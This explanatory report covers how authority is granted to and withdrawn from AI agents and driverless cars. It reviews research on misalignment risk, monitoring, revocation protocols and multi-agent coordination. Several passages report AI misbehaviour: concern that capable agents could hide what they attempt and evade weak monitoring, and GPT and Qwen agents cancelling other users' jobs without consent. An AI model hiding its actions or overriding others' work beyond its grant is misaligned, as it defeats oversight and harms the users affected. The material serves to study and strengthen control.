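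These numbers are invented, but AI companies face the same problem. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It relied partly on the good record of its earlier models, claiming that experience with them made severe, unknown misalignment unlikely in the newer ones.

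METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July 2026 had indeed been low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

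Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They were also judging the chance of a catastrophe, not whether a coding agent will break a website, but their reasoning applies to both. If an agent's record is good because its abilities are limited, the record becomes less relevant with each upgrade.

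It can also be unclear when abilities have passed an important point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

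Owners can learn more from an agent's record if it includes attempts as well as harm. If an agent tried 40 times to open a forbidden folder and failed each time, a record of harm alone would leave out this worrying behavior. Recording attempts is less useful for agents capable enough to hide what they are trying to do, and those are the agents whose records matter most.

### Two systems that adjust authority during the work

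If an agent's record can go out of date, its authority must be able to decrease as well as increase. Two papers from November 2026 describe systems that adjust an agent's authority while it is working.

The system described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) counts a test result as evidence only if it is both *valid* (genuine and unexpired) and *applicable* (present conditions match those of the test). The system works out which claims about the agent that evidence still supports, then sets the agent's authority according to the owner's policy. As in Zhang and Zhang's model, that authority can't exceed a ceiling the owner has declared.

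Suppose a trading agent did well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market suddenly becomes volatile, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. The system can then lower the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each trade, or let the agent only make recommendations. These restrictions are justified because the owner no longer has evidence for trusting the agent with so much, even though it has done nothing wrong.

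Shajari tested a prototype on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests checked that authority shrank when evidence stopped applying and recovered when it applied again, that irrelevant changes had no effect, and that the system rejected orders it had approved under an earlier level of authority. They covered one field and checked only whether the software worked as designed, so they don't show how much harm it would prevent.

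The demonstrated results also don't include an agent gaining authority it had never held. They cover only contraction and recovery, and recovery returns authority the agent held before, on evidence the owner already had. The design allows for progressive expansion, which would mean gathering new evidence and giving the agent new authority step by step.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured how a simpler rule behaves. It combines estimates of trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R), each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

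g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. To rise one level, an agent needs three readings in a row at least 0.05 above the next boundary. If the score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new score.

The researchers tested the rule on 100 artificial sequences of readings, in which conditions deteriorated for 20 readings and then improved. They compared it with a symmetric rule, which requires three readings in a row to move in either direction. When conditions collapsed suddenly, the researchers' rule cut authority immediately in every sequence, while the symmetric rule took two more readings. When the same decline was spread over several readings, the symmetric rule was faster.

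| How the decline arrived | Sequences in which the new rule cut authority | Readings with too much authority, out of 20: new rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 of 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 readings | 4 of 100 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 readings | 0 of 100 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 readings | 0 of 100 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

"Too much" here means more than the score supported at that moment. The new rule depends on the size of a single drop, however low the score has become. An agent whose score fell from 0.66 to 0.30 in four steps of 0.09 would keep the second-highest level of authority, although its score now supported only the second-lowest.

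An agent's level can also depend more on past readings than on present ones. In one of the researchers' examples, two agents had the same score of 0.536, but one held level 0 and the other level 3 because their earlier scores differed. An owner who looked only at the level would learn more about each agent's history than about its present condition.

These tests used no real agents, and the levels didn't correspond to particular permissions. But the weakness follows from the rule itself, so it doesn't depend on how realistic the readings were. It's also plausible that an agent would get worse gradually. Zhang and Zhang cite research in which even harmless experience, stored in memory, made agents less safe in high-risk settings. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that cuts authority whenever the score is too low for the current level, but they haven't tested it.

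## Whether access can be withdrawn in time

*Revocation*, the withdrawal of access granted earlier, protects nobody until the services an agent uses stop acting on its old authority. It matters most to people who grant the widest access, because they usually count on it to work. A company that widens access in stages expects to be able to move a failing agent back a stage, and one that issues credentials expects to be able to cancel them.

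Three delays determine how much an agent can do in the meantime: the time until somebody notices the problem (t<sub>n</sub>), the time they take to decide what to do (t<sub>d</sub>), and the time until their decision takes effect everywhere (t<sub>e</sub>). If the agent performs a actions a minute, it can carry out another

a × (t<sub>n</sub> + t<sub>d</sub> + t<sub>e</sub>)

actions. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 60 requests a minute. Its owner notices a fault after half an hour and takes ten minutes to decide, and the services need five more minutes to cut the agent off. By then it will have made 2,700 requests, and instant revocation would have prevented only 300 of them.

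### Four ways of stopping an agent

If the developer from the earlier examples regrets letting the coding agent push a change, they can let its token expire, revoke the token, cancel the task or end the agent's process. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what such steps prove, and all of them leave gaps.

| Step | What it proves | What may still be running |
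|---|---|---|
| Letting the token expire | Services that check the time will refuse the token | Work they accepted earlier; other credentials that somebody obtained with the token |
| Revoking the token | The authorisation server no longer recognises that token | The same, plus requests to services that rely on an earlier check |
| Cancelling the task | A service received the request to stop, or tried to stop | Sub-tasks, and messages the task has already sent |
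| Ending the process | One program has stopped on one machine | Remote tasks, timers, queued messages and credentials stored elsewhere |

The developer could take all four steps and still see the change go live. The push may have started an automated job that deploys new code with its own credentials, and none of the four steps affects that job.

Expiry works even when nobody has noticed a problem or the owner can't reach the agent, but it is slow. If an agent renews its token every ten minutes and its owner decides to refuse the next renewal, the agent keeps its access for up to ten more minutes, or five on average. A shorter lifetime reduces the delay, but then a brief fault in the authorisation server will interrupt agents that are working properly. Clocks can also be wrong, so Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that access has ended only when the service has a trustworthy source of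 time and allows for errors.

How quickly a token's revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. A service that checks with the authorisation server on every request detects a revocation at once. One that only verifies the token's signature may accept a revoked token until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues recommend unreadable tokens for privacy. Services have to check these with the authorisation server, so using them also makes revocation faster.

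The Model Context Protocol and A2A both define cancellation as only a request, because a remote service may already have done something it can't undo. Zhu and Wang point out that stopping a task gets harder as it progresses. A service can discard a task it hasn't accepted. After it accepts the task, a message may be waiting in a queue, and after work begins, other agents may hold credentials. Near the end, the final action may happen before the cancellation takes effect. They cite research on agent frameworks in which tasks kept running after a cancellation or timeout, or ran a second time.

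Users may also misjudge what they have withdrawn, as with the reopened Claude Cowork session that still had access to a folder.

### A purchase that survives three successful stops

Zhu and Wang's main counterexample involves a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for more than one user. Suppose Maria, the purchasing manager from the earlier example, has an agent that buys company records through such a worker. Ben, in the finance department, uses the same worker under his own grant.

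1. Maria's agent reserves $50 worth of records and puts the order in a queue, which stores it so that a crash won't lose it.
2. Maria decides to stop the agent. She cancels its task, and the service confirms the cancellation.
3. The authorisation server revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process exits.
5. The worker takes the order from the queue and completes the purchase.

Maria's three attempts to stop the agent all succeeded, and their confirmations were accurate. The purchase still went through because the service checked the agent's authority when it accepted the order, but not when the worker completed it.

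Maria could instead shut down everything her agent had used, including the worker. That would stop the purchase, but it would also stop Ben's job, although nobody has withdrawn his permission. Leaving the worker running is risky too, because its software may have recorded Maria's order as part of Ben's work. The order would then still be authorized under his name, even after she withdrew her permission.

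### Retiring a grant and fencing the services

Zhu and Wang aim for something narrower than stopping all activity. They want proof that no service will accept another consequential action on the strength of one particular grant, a state they call *quiescence*. Their protocol would deal with Maria's grant in this order:

1. A central ledger retires the grant. From then on, nobody can use it to issue new permissions or widen existing ones. In the same step, the ledger fixes a list of the services that could still act on the grant and a list of the messages already sent under it.
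2. Every listed service puts up a *fence* at the point where it commits to an action, such as taking a payment. The fence rejects any later action that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service supplies a receipt for every action it accepted under the grant before its fence went up, if that action was still unfinished when the ledger retired the grant or came afterwards.
4. The services account for messages in transit. Each message has a unique number and has to end in one of three ways: a known job accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires.
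5. A verifier compares all the evidence and reports the outcome.

The fences are necessary because notice of the retired grant reaches services at different times. The records service can still carry out an order that arrives after the ledger has retired the grant but before the fence is up. The protocol doesn't reverse such an order, but it makes sure Maria finds out about it.

Counting messages closes a gap that the fences leave in the evidence. One service might report that it has nothing left to send, just after sending an order. The receiving service might report that nothing has arrived, just before the order does. Both reports are correct, yet the order is still on its way. If S is the set of messages sent under the grant and E is the set whose endings are on record, the verifier therefore requires

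S = E.

It compares the individual messages because totals can mislead. If one message were lost and another counted twice, the totals would still match.

The verifier can report three outcomes. *Quiescent* means every fence is up and every message, job and accepted action is accounted for. *Not quiescent* means the verifier has found something that breaks the conditions, such as a job that can still act or an action that got past a fence. *Indeterminate* means evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. A timeout never changes *not quiescent* or *indeterminate* to *quiescent*, however long Maria waits.

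Ben's work can continue because the protocol records which grants each job depends on. For a job x, let Σ(x) be the collection of smallest sets of grants that would each be enough to authorise it. After Maria withdraws grant A, the job can continue only if there is a set W such that

W ∈ Σ(x) and A ∉ W,

and every grant in W is still in force. If Σ(x) = {{A}, {B}}, either grant is enough, so a job that was running under A can switch to B. If Σ(x) = {{A, B}}, the job needs both and has to stop. A switch requires a new authorisation decision and can't widen the job. Maria's order depends on her grant alone, so it can't continue under Ben's.

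### What the tests and the proof establish

Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 17 cases. In the most informative cases, they scheduled an action and then tried to stop it in different ways.

| What the software did after scheduling the action | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Retired the grant but put up no fence | 1 | The service accepted it |
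| Retired the grant and put up a fence | 2 | The service rejected it both times |
| Did the same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | The service rejected it |
| Did the same while another process held old records | 1 | The service rejected it |

The action and the order of events were the same in the first three rows, so the fence must have caused the different outcomes. The remaining cases covered situations such as shared work, messages in transit and missing evidence. All 17 ended as the researchers had specified beforehand, and a separately written checker agreed with every result.

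The researchers also altered records of these runs to break the protocol's rules, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the grant was retired. They recalculated the checksums so that the records still looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 altered records, which shows that it checks the recorded events as well as whether the file has changed.

These perfect scores don't show how often the protocol would work in practice. The same researchers designed the cases, the expected results and the checker, and everything ran locally, with harmless records in place of real actions and no commercial services involved. The failures are more convincing than the successes, because a single action after a confirmed cancellation shows that confirmation doesn't guarantee actions have stopped.

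The general guarantee comes from a proof, which has nine assumptions. The most demanding are that:

- the list includes every service that could act on the grant
- every protected action passes a fence that works
- the records show correctly which grants each job depends on
- services account for each message between them exactly once.

The proof therefore relies on complete mediation, as Zhang and Zhang's ceiling does. A forgotten service with its own route to the company's money would make a "quiescent" result wrong. The verifier reports "indeterminate" if it detects that some evidence is missing, but it can't account for a service that nobody knew about. The guarantee also fails if an attacker takes over a fence or the verifier's signing key.

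Proving that the process eventually finishes requires two further assumptions, roughly that services eventually respond and that messages eventually arrive or expire. Maria can use the protocol to find out whether her agent's access has ended. But even with these assumptions, the proof sets no limit on how long a withdrawal takes, and the tests don't show how long one would take across real services.

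### Services that reveal nothing

Suppose one of the services passes orders to an outside supplier. The supplier offers no way to ask about an order, block it or give it an enforced deadline, and it sends no final receipt. It may have dropped Maria's order, or it may complete it on Friday. Everything she can observe today would be the same either way, so no method can tell the two cases apart. Zhu and Wang prove that "indeterminate" is the only sound answer here.

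That answer may be common at first. An ordinary cancellation message from the Model Context Protocol or A2A isn't enough evidence for a positive result, so services would have to add fences and receipts. The services' operators would pay for these, while the agents' owners would get most of the benefit.

An owner can still limit the damage from a service like this before granting access. If Maria's agent can use only $50 of prepaid credit with the supplier, a failed revocation costs her at most $50. Fixed limits are useful because they work even when nobody can tell whether revocation has worked.

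Revoking access can't undo what an agent has already done, so even fast revocation is weak protection when a grant allows irreversible actions.

### California's emergency geofences

Withdrawing a driverless car's access to an area is easier to verify, because officials can usually see whether the car has left. Since 1 July 2026, California has also had a fast way to withdraw that access. A 2024 law, AB 1777, lets police officers, dispatchers and other first responders send a company an *emergency geofencing message*, which directs its cars to leave or avoid an area. According to the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), they can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates.

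Accounts of the law's two-minute deadline differ. The California DMV announced that companies must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which could mean that the cars have to be gone by then. The California State Assembly's analysis, *AB 1777*, and the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), are ambiguous in the same way.

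Under the statute, the company "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving the message. The statute sets no deadline for clearing the area. The California DMV explains that commenters objected to its draft rules for going further than the statute, and that it changed its definition of an "avoidance area" to match the statute.

In an emergency, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour could cover a mile in the two minutes the company has to pass on an official's message, and enter the area before the message reaches it. A car already inside might need several more minutes to get out through blocked streets. The company would still have met its deadline. However, the California DMV says that cars inside must leave and that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit over violations, depending on the circumstances.

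A geofence message must state how long the restriction will initially last, and an official can extend it. Cars may return when the geofence expires, whereas an agent loses access when its token expires. If an official is too busy to extend the geofence, robotaxis could drive back into an emergency. The Assembly's analysis describes a provision under which officials would have told companies when the situation was over, but the statute has no such requirement.

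The system also takes time to set up. A company has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending messages, so a fire department that waits until its first emergency to begin setup may be too late.

### Why a moving car can't simply stop

Cutting a self-driving car's power or ordering it to brake could leave it in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. Its passengers also need somewhere safe to get out. A car that loses access to a road therefore needs permission to keep using it until it reaches a safe place to stop.

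California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), a proposed version of the state's deployment rules, lists ways a car could react when it is outside its operational design domain. It could hand control to a driver, move a safe distance from the traffic lanes, or keep going until it reaches a place where it can make a controlled stop.

AB 1777 also gives emergency crews ways to deal with a car that is in the wrong place. Companies must answer their emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. Because either stopping or moving the car can be the wrong choice, the remote operator who answers must be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it.

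A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how hard it can be to choose between stopping a vehicle where it is and letting it move somewhere safer. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here the robotaxi should have stayed where it was.

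Stopping software abruptly can also do harm. If a developer ends the coding agent's process halfway through a deployment, some servers may run the new code and others the old. The fence in Zhu and Wang's protocol blocks new actions but lets a service finish actions it has already committed to, which partly avoids this problem.

### The order that took Waymo off California's freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo began carrying passengers on Los Angeles freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway sections closed for construction. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in May and filed a recall, under which it would keep the affected cars off freeways until it had updated their software. It began returning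 to freeways in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

The problem came back in November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there was no collision.

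On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" by repeatedly entering active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The DMV noted that they had done so despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May.

The order appears to rest on powers in the April 2026 rules. According to Covington, the DMV may revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard", the phrase the DMV used about Waymo. The rules also let it impose narrower restrictions when public safety requires them, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV limited where Waymo could operate and left its permits otherwise in place.

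Waymo can therefore keep carrying passengers on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week across all its markets. It also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the California DMV has no authority. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter adds that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

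To regain freeway access, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their design domain. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV will review the company's fixes and then decide. As of 18 November, the DMV had not said when it would decide, and the restriction appears to have remained in force in early December.

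The DMV's decision probably took longer to make than to carry out. The DMV acted six days after Waymo's cars entered the closure on Route 101, and a robotaxi company can presumably change its whole fleet's permitted roads much faster. Measured from the similar incidents in May, the hazard lasted nearly six months, except for the weeks when Waymo kept its cars off freeways. The software update that justified their return in July evidently hadn't fixed the problem.

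Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all kinds of driving, and closed freeway lanes make up too little of that driving to affect it much.

### Withdrawing one place or the whole permit

In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On 24 October, three weeks after a collision with a pedestrian, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Some suspensions at the time required 30 days' notice, according to Justia's *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* (2024), but the DMV cited safety grounds that allowed it to act at once.

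| | Emergency geofence | Waymo, November 2026 | Cruise, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A first responder or dispatcher | The DMV | The DMV |
| What the company loses | One area, for a limited time | All freeways in California | All driverless operation in California |
| How long it takes | Two minutes to instruct the fleet | Six days from the Route 101 incident | 22 days from the collision |
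| What can continue | Driving everywhere else | Driverless rides on other streets; freeway tests with a person at the wheel | Tests with a safety driver |
| How access returns | The restriction ends | The DMV accepts evidence of a fix | The DMV is satisfied that the cars are safe |

Withdrawing access to one type of road, such as freeways, keeps most of a useful service running. It also makes it easier for regulators to act early, because they have less to lose by being wrong. If they could only shut down the whole company, they might wait for more evidence.

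A partial restriction is adequate only if the fault is confined to the area the restriction covers. Keeping Waymo off freeways sends more of its cars onto city streets, which also have construction zones. The restriction is still reasonable because the lower speeds there reduce the likely harm, but it doesn't fix whatever makes the cars misjudge a closure.

The case for suspending a whole permit is strongest when the regulator no longer trusts the company's evidence about a failure, because it then can't tell which roads or conditions would be safe to leave open. The DMV said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and had first shown it video of the collision that left out the car dragging the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this.

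Suspension is also much more disruptive. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and had not resumed driverless rides for the public in California by the time General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

If a coding agent has handled one database badly, its owner can withdraw access to that database and let the agent continue with other work. If an attacker may have control of the agent, the owner should withdraw all of the agent's access, because an attacker who loses one permission can try the others.

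## Whether separately authorised agents can share space and resources

Owners usually decide what an agent may spend, read or enter one agent at a time. This is simpler to manage, because nobody has to know what the other agents are doing. But agents share accounts, roads and airspace, so two grants that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Two small examples show when separate grants are not enough.

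### Two agents and one account

Suppose a firm has $100 in an account and lets each of two purchasing agents spend up to $80 of it. Both agents check the balance before they pay.

| Time | First agent | Second agent | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the balance: $100 | | $100 |
| 10:00:01 | | Reads the balance: $100 | $100 |
| 10:00:02 | Pays $80 | | $20 |
| 10:00:03 | | Pays $80 | −$60 |

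Agents that share an account can overdraw it even if each stays within its own limit and checks the balance first. The balance can change between an agent's check and its payment, a problem programmers call a race condition. A second check would shorten this gap but not close it.

A *reservation* closes the gap by making the check and the claim a single step. Let M be the money in the account and R the amount that agents have reserved but not yet paid. The account handles one request at a time and accepts a new reservation of x dollars only if

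R + x ≤ M.

The first agent's request succeeds because 0 + 80 is less than 100. The second agent's request fails because 80 + 80 is more than 100, so that agent has to reserve $20 or less, wait, or go back to its owner. When the first agent pays, M and R both fall by 80. R therefore never exceeds M, and the agents can't overdraw the account unless one of them can pay without a reservation.

Reservations can also leave money unused or block work. An agent may reserve $80 and spend only $15, after the account has turned the other agent away. If an agent crashes while holding a reservation, the money stays locked until the reservation expires, and the account must then refuse a payment that arrives late. Agents that need the same two things can block each other. One drone may have reserved a landing pad and be waiting for a flight corridor, while another has reserved the corridor and is waiting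 for the pad. This can't happen if every agent reserves the pad before the corridor.

As with Maria's budget, the firm could split the money in advance, but with $50 each, neither agent could make an $80 purchase.

### One agent reads the secret and another sends it

Suppose one agent may read the firm's customer list but can't contact anyone outside the firm, while a second agent may email suppliers but can't open the list. The first agent saves notes in a shared folder, including a few customers' details, and the second copies the notes into an email. Neither agent has done anything its grant forbids.

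If E(G) is the set of effects that agents holding the grants G can bring about, the difficulty is that

E({g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>}) can be larger than E({g<sub>1</sub>}) ∪ E({g<sub>2</sub>}).

A reservation doesn't help, because reading a list doesn't use it up. The mail service instead needs a history that covers both agents:

1. When the first agent opens the customer list, the history marks that agent as holding customer data.
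2. When it saves its notes, the file gets the same mark.
3. When the second agent reads the file, it gets the mark too.
4. When it tries to email a supplier, the mail service consults the history and refuses, or asks a person.

This is information-flow control extended across agents. If each agent had a separate history, the second agent's history would show only that it had read an ordinary file. The order of events also matters, because an email the second agent sent before reading the notes would have been harmless.

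The marks tend to spread. If every agent in an office uses the same folder, most of them may soon be unable to email anyone, and somebody has to decide which files are safe to release. The history also misses any route that nobody records. For example, an agent could pass on a customer's name in the title of a calendar event.

### How drones reserve airspace

Airspace resembles the shared account, because two drones can each have permission to fly in an area that is safe for only one at a time. *Strategic deconfliction* compares planned flights before take-off so that no two drones occupy the same airspace at the same time. In outline, it works like this:

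1. An operator declares a volume of airspace and a period of time, with some margin for wind and navigation errors.
2. A service compares the declaration with the flights it has already accepted.
3. If there is no conflict, the service accepts the flight, and later flights have to avoid it.
4. If there is a conflict, one operator replans. The simplest rule is that whoever declared second has to change.

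Two flights conflict only if they overlap in both horizontal directions, in height and in time. A range from a to b overlaps a range from c to d when a < d and c < b. In this invented example, a delivery flight already has its slot when another operator declares a survey flight.

| | Delivery | Survey | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west position | 0–2 km | 1.5–3 km | Yes |
| North–south position | 0–0.2 km | 0–1 km | Yes |
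| Height | 200–300 feet | 250–350 feet | Yes |
| Time | 14:00–14:10 | 14:05–14:30 | Yes |

Removing any one of the overlaps is enough to resolve the conflict, so the survey could start at 14:10 or fly between 300 and 400 feet, though a cautious service would leave a gap. The first-come rule is easy to apply, but it rewards operators for claiming large volumes early. An operator that reserved a whole valley for the afternoon would be safe but keep everyone else out.

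The FAA has proposed that certified companies, called "automated data service providers", provide this service. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), a law firm's summary, they would also need the FAA's authorisation for each service they offer. One service is conformance monitoring, which generally means checking that a drone stays within its declared plan. Providers supporting riskier flights would face stricter requirements. A drone operator could hire a provider or qualify as its own.

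The proposal therefore doesn't create one national allocator. Providers would have to exchange data securely and be able to prove who sent each message. As with the overdrawn account, two providers might accept conflicting flights before hearing from each other, so whatever system they use must ensure that only one of the two reservations succeeds.

### Who gives way to a plane that nobody declared

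Strategic deconfliction covers only declared flights. A small crewed plane flying low over farmland may not be in the system, and the FAA's plan for encounters with such planes has caused a dispute.

Drones would have to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), they would also have to yield to crewed aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, in the busy airspace around larger airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise, drones would normally have the right of way.

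Many commenters on the proposal thought that rules that change from place to place would confuse pilots. Some thought it dangerous to make crewed aircraft yield to drones at all. Commenters also disagreed about who should pay to help drones detect crewed aircraft. Many wanted crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry a broadcasting device, perhaps a cheap portable one. Others said drone operators should pay to fit sensors that detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting, but critics called these sensors expensive and unproven at scale. The FAA had considered requiring crewed aircraft to broadcast below 500 feet but left this out because of the burden on their owners. It reopened comments on these questions for two weeks, until 11 February 2026, and the final rule may differ from the proposal on them.

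A right-of-way rule prevents a collision only if the party that has to yield can detect the other. The pilot of a fast plane may not see a small drone in time, and a drone without sensors can't detect a plane that isn't broadcasting. Giving the drone priority in that encounter mainly settles who was at fault. A broadcasting device in the plane would do more for safety, because the drone could then get out of the way. The drone is easier to redirect and has nobody on board.

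### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

A driverless car can block a fire engine even when it is inside its permitted area and on a road it handles well.

NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA disagreed that such scenes are rare exceptions. It planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. It also said it would keep using its enforcement powers, but named no penalties.

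TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car. In one, an officer was responding to a mass shooting. KJZZ (2026) relayed a report of similar interference by a smaller machine, a DoorDash delivery robot that entered an armed police operation in Chandler, Arizona, in June and did not respond to orders to leave.

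California has since passed SB 1246, a law with penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported on 2 October that a company could be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), cities and counties can sue to enforce the law and keep the money, but the law doesn't take effect until 1 July 2028.

Under the 30-minute limit, a car could hold up an ambulance for 20 minutes without triggering that fine. The California Assembly Transportation Committee analysed a version of the bill that gave a car five minutes to clear a traffic lane if it could still drive, and 30 if it needed towing or a visit from staff. The five-minute limit better reflects the danger of delaying an ambulance.

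Some of the worst obstructions involve many cars at once. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Emergency crews who tried to reach the companies for help reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. A car that stops when it is unsure is usually just a nuisance, but 1,500 stopping together can block traffic across a city, and they all need help at the same moment. A safety test of a single car would not reveal this problem. SB 1246 requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may have to run at once, and to tell local authorities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure.

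Emergency geofences help only once an official has sent one, and the first driverless cars may reach a fire before that happens. Those cars have to recognise the scene and keep clear on their own. A federal bill described in KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* would improve coordination between driverless car companies and emergency crews. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, the bill would create national response standards, a 24-hour hotline and a process for issuing geofence notices.

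### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

Reservations stop agents from overspending a shared budget, but they don't determine which agent should get the last $20. The agents could decide that among themselves, or their users could all rely on one agent.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent, with the agents able to exchange messages, to having a single coordinator serve everyone. It used 77 simulated scenarios in which several users wanted something from a resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The scenarios were tested on up to five AI models, usually with 20 runs of each. The results for Claude Opus 5 were typical in direction, though the size of the gap between the two arrangements varied between models.

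| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of the changes included, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
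| Group orders and bookings | The final order respects one user's particular request | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the separate agents' rate |

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed nearly three times the available budget. Somebody had to drop the less important jobs, but no agent was responsible for doing so. Larger teams did worse, partly because most of their agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% with four researchers to 10% with sixteen.

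The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall. An owner could prevent the interference by letting each agent control only its own jobs, but then an agent couldn't stop another's low-value job to make room for an urgent one. The score measures the group's total, so it doesn't show whether the researcher who lost a job would accept the result.

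The group orders failed in much the same way as the shared account. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the user's request, but the message was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The order reflected the user's request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without the check. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely helped, at 47.4%.

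A lead agent helped more with the computing budget. When the researchers added an agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator. At the clinic, giving every agent three instructions was enough to beat the coordinator: don't offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information that arrives through another caller, and book before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

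The comparison favours the instructed teams, because the coordinator didn't receive the same advice. The researchers also wrote the instructions after seeing what had gone wrong, which an owner facing a new problem can't do. The coordinator saw every user's requests, which competing firms or patients with private illnesses may not agree to. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that competent agents with reasonable grants can do badly together, because the researchers chose tasks that the models could handle individually.

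### Nine agents and nobody responsible for safety

Agents that work for one owner can still leave something undone that each considers outside its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a nine-agent team of a manager and eight coders. The study used five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

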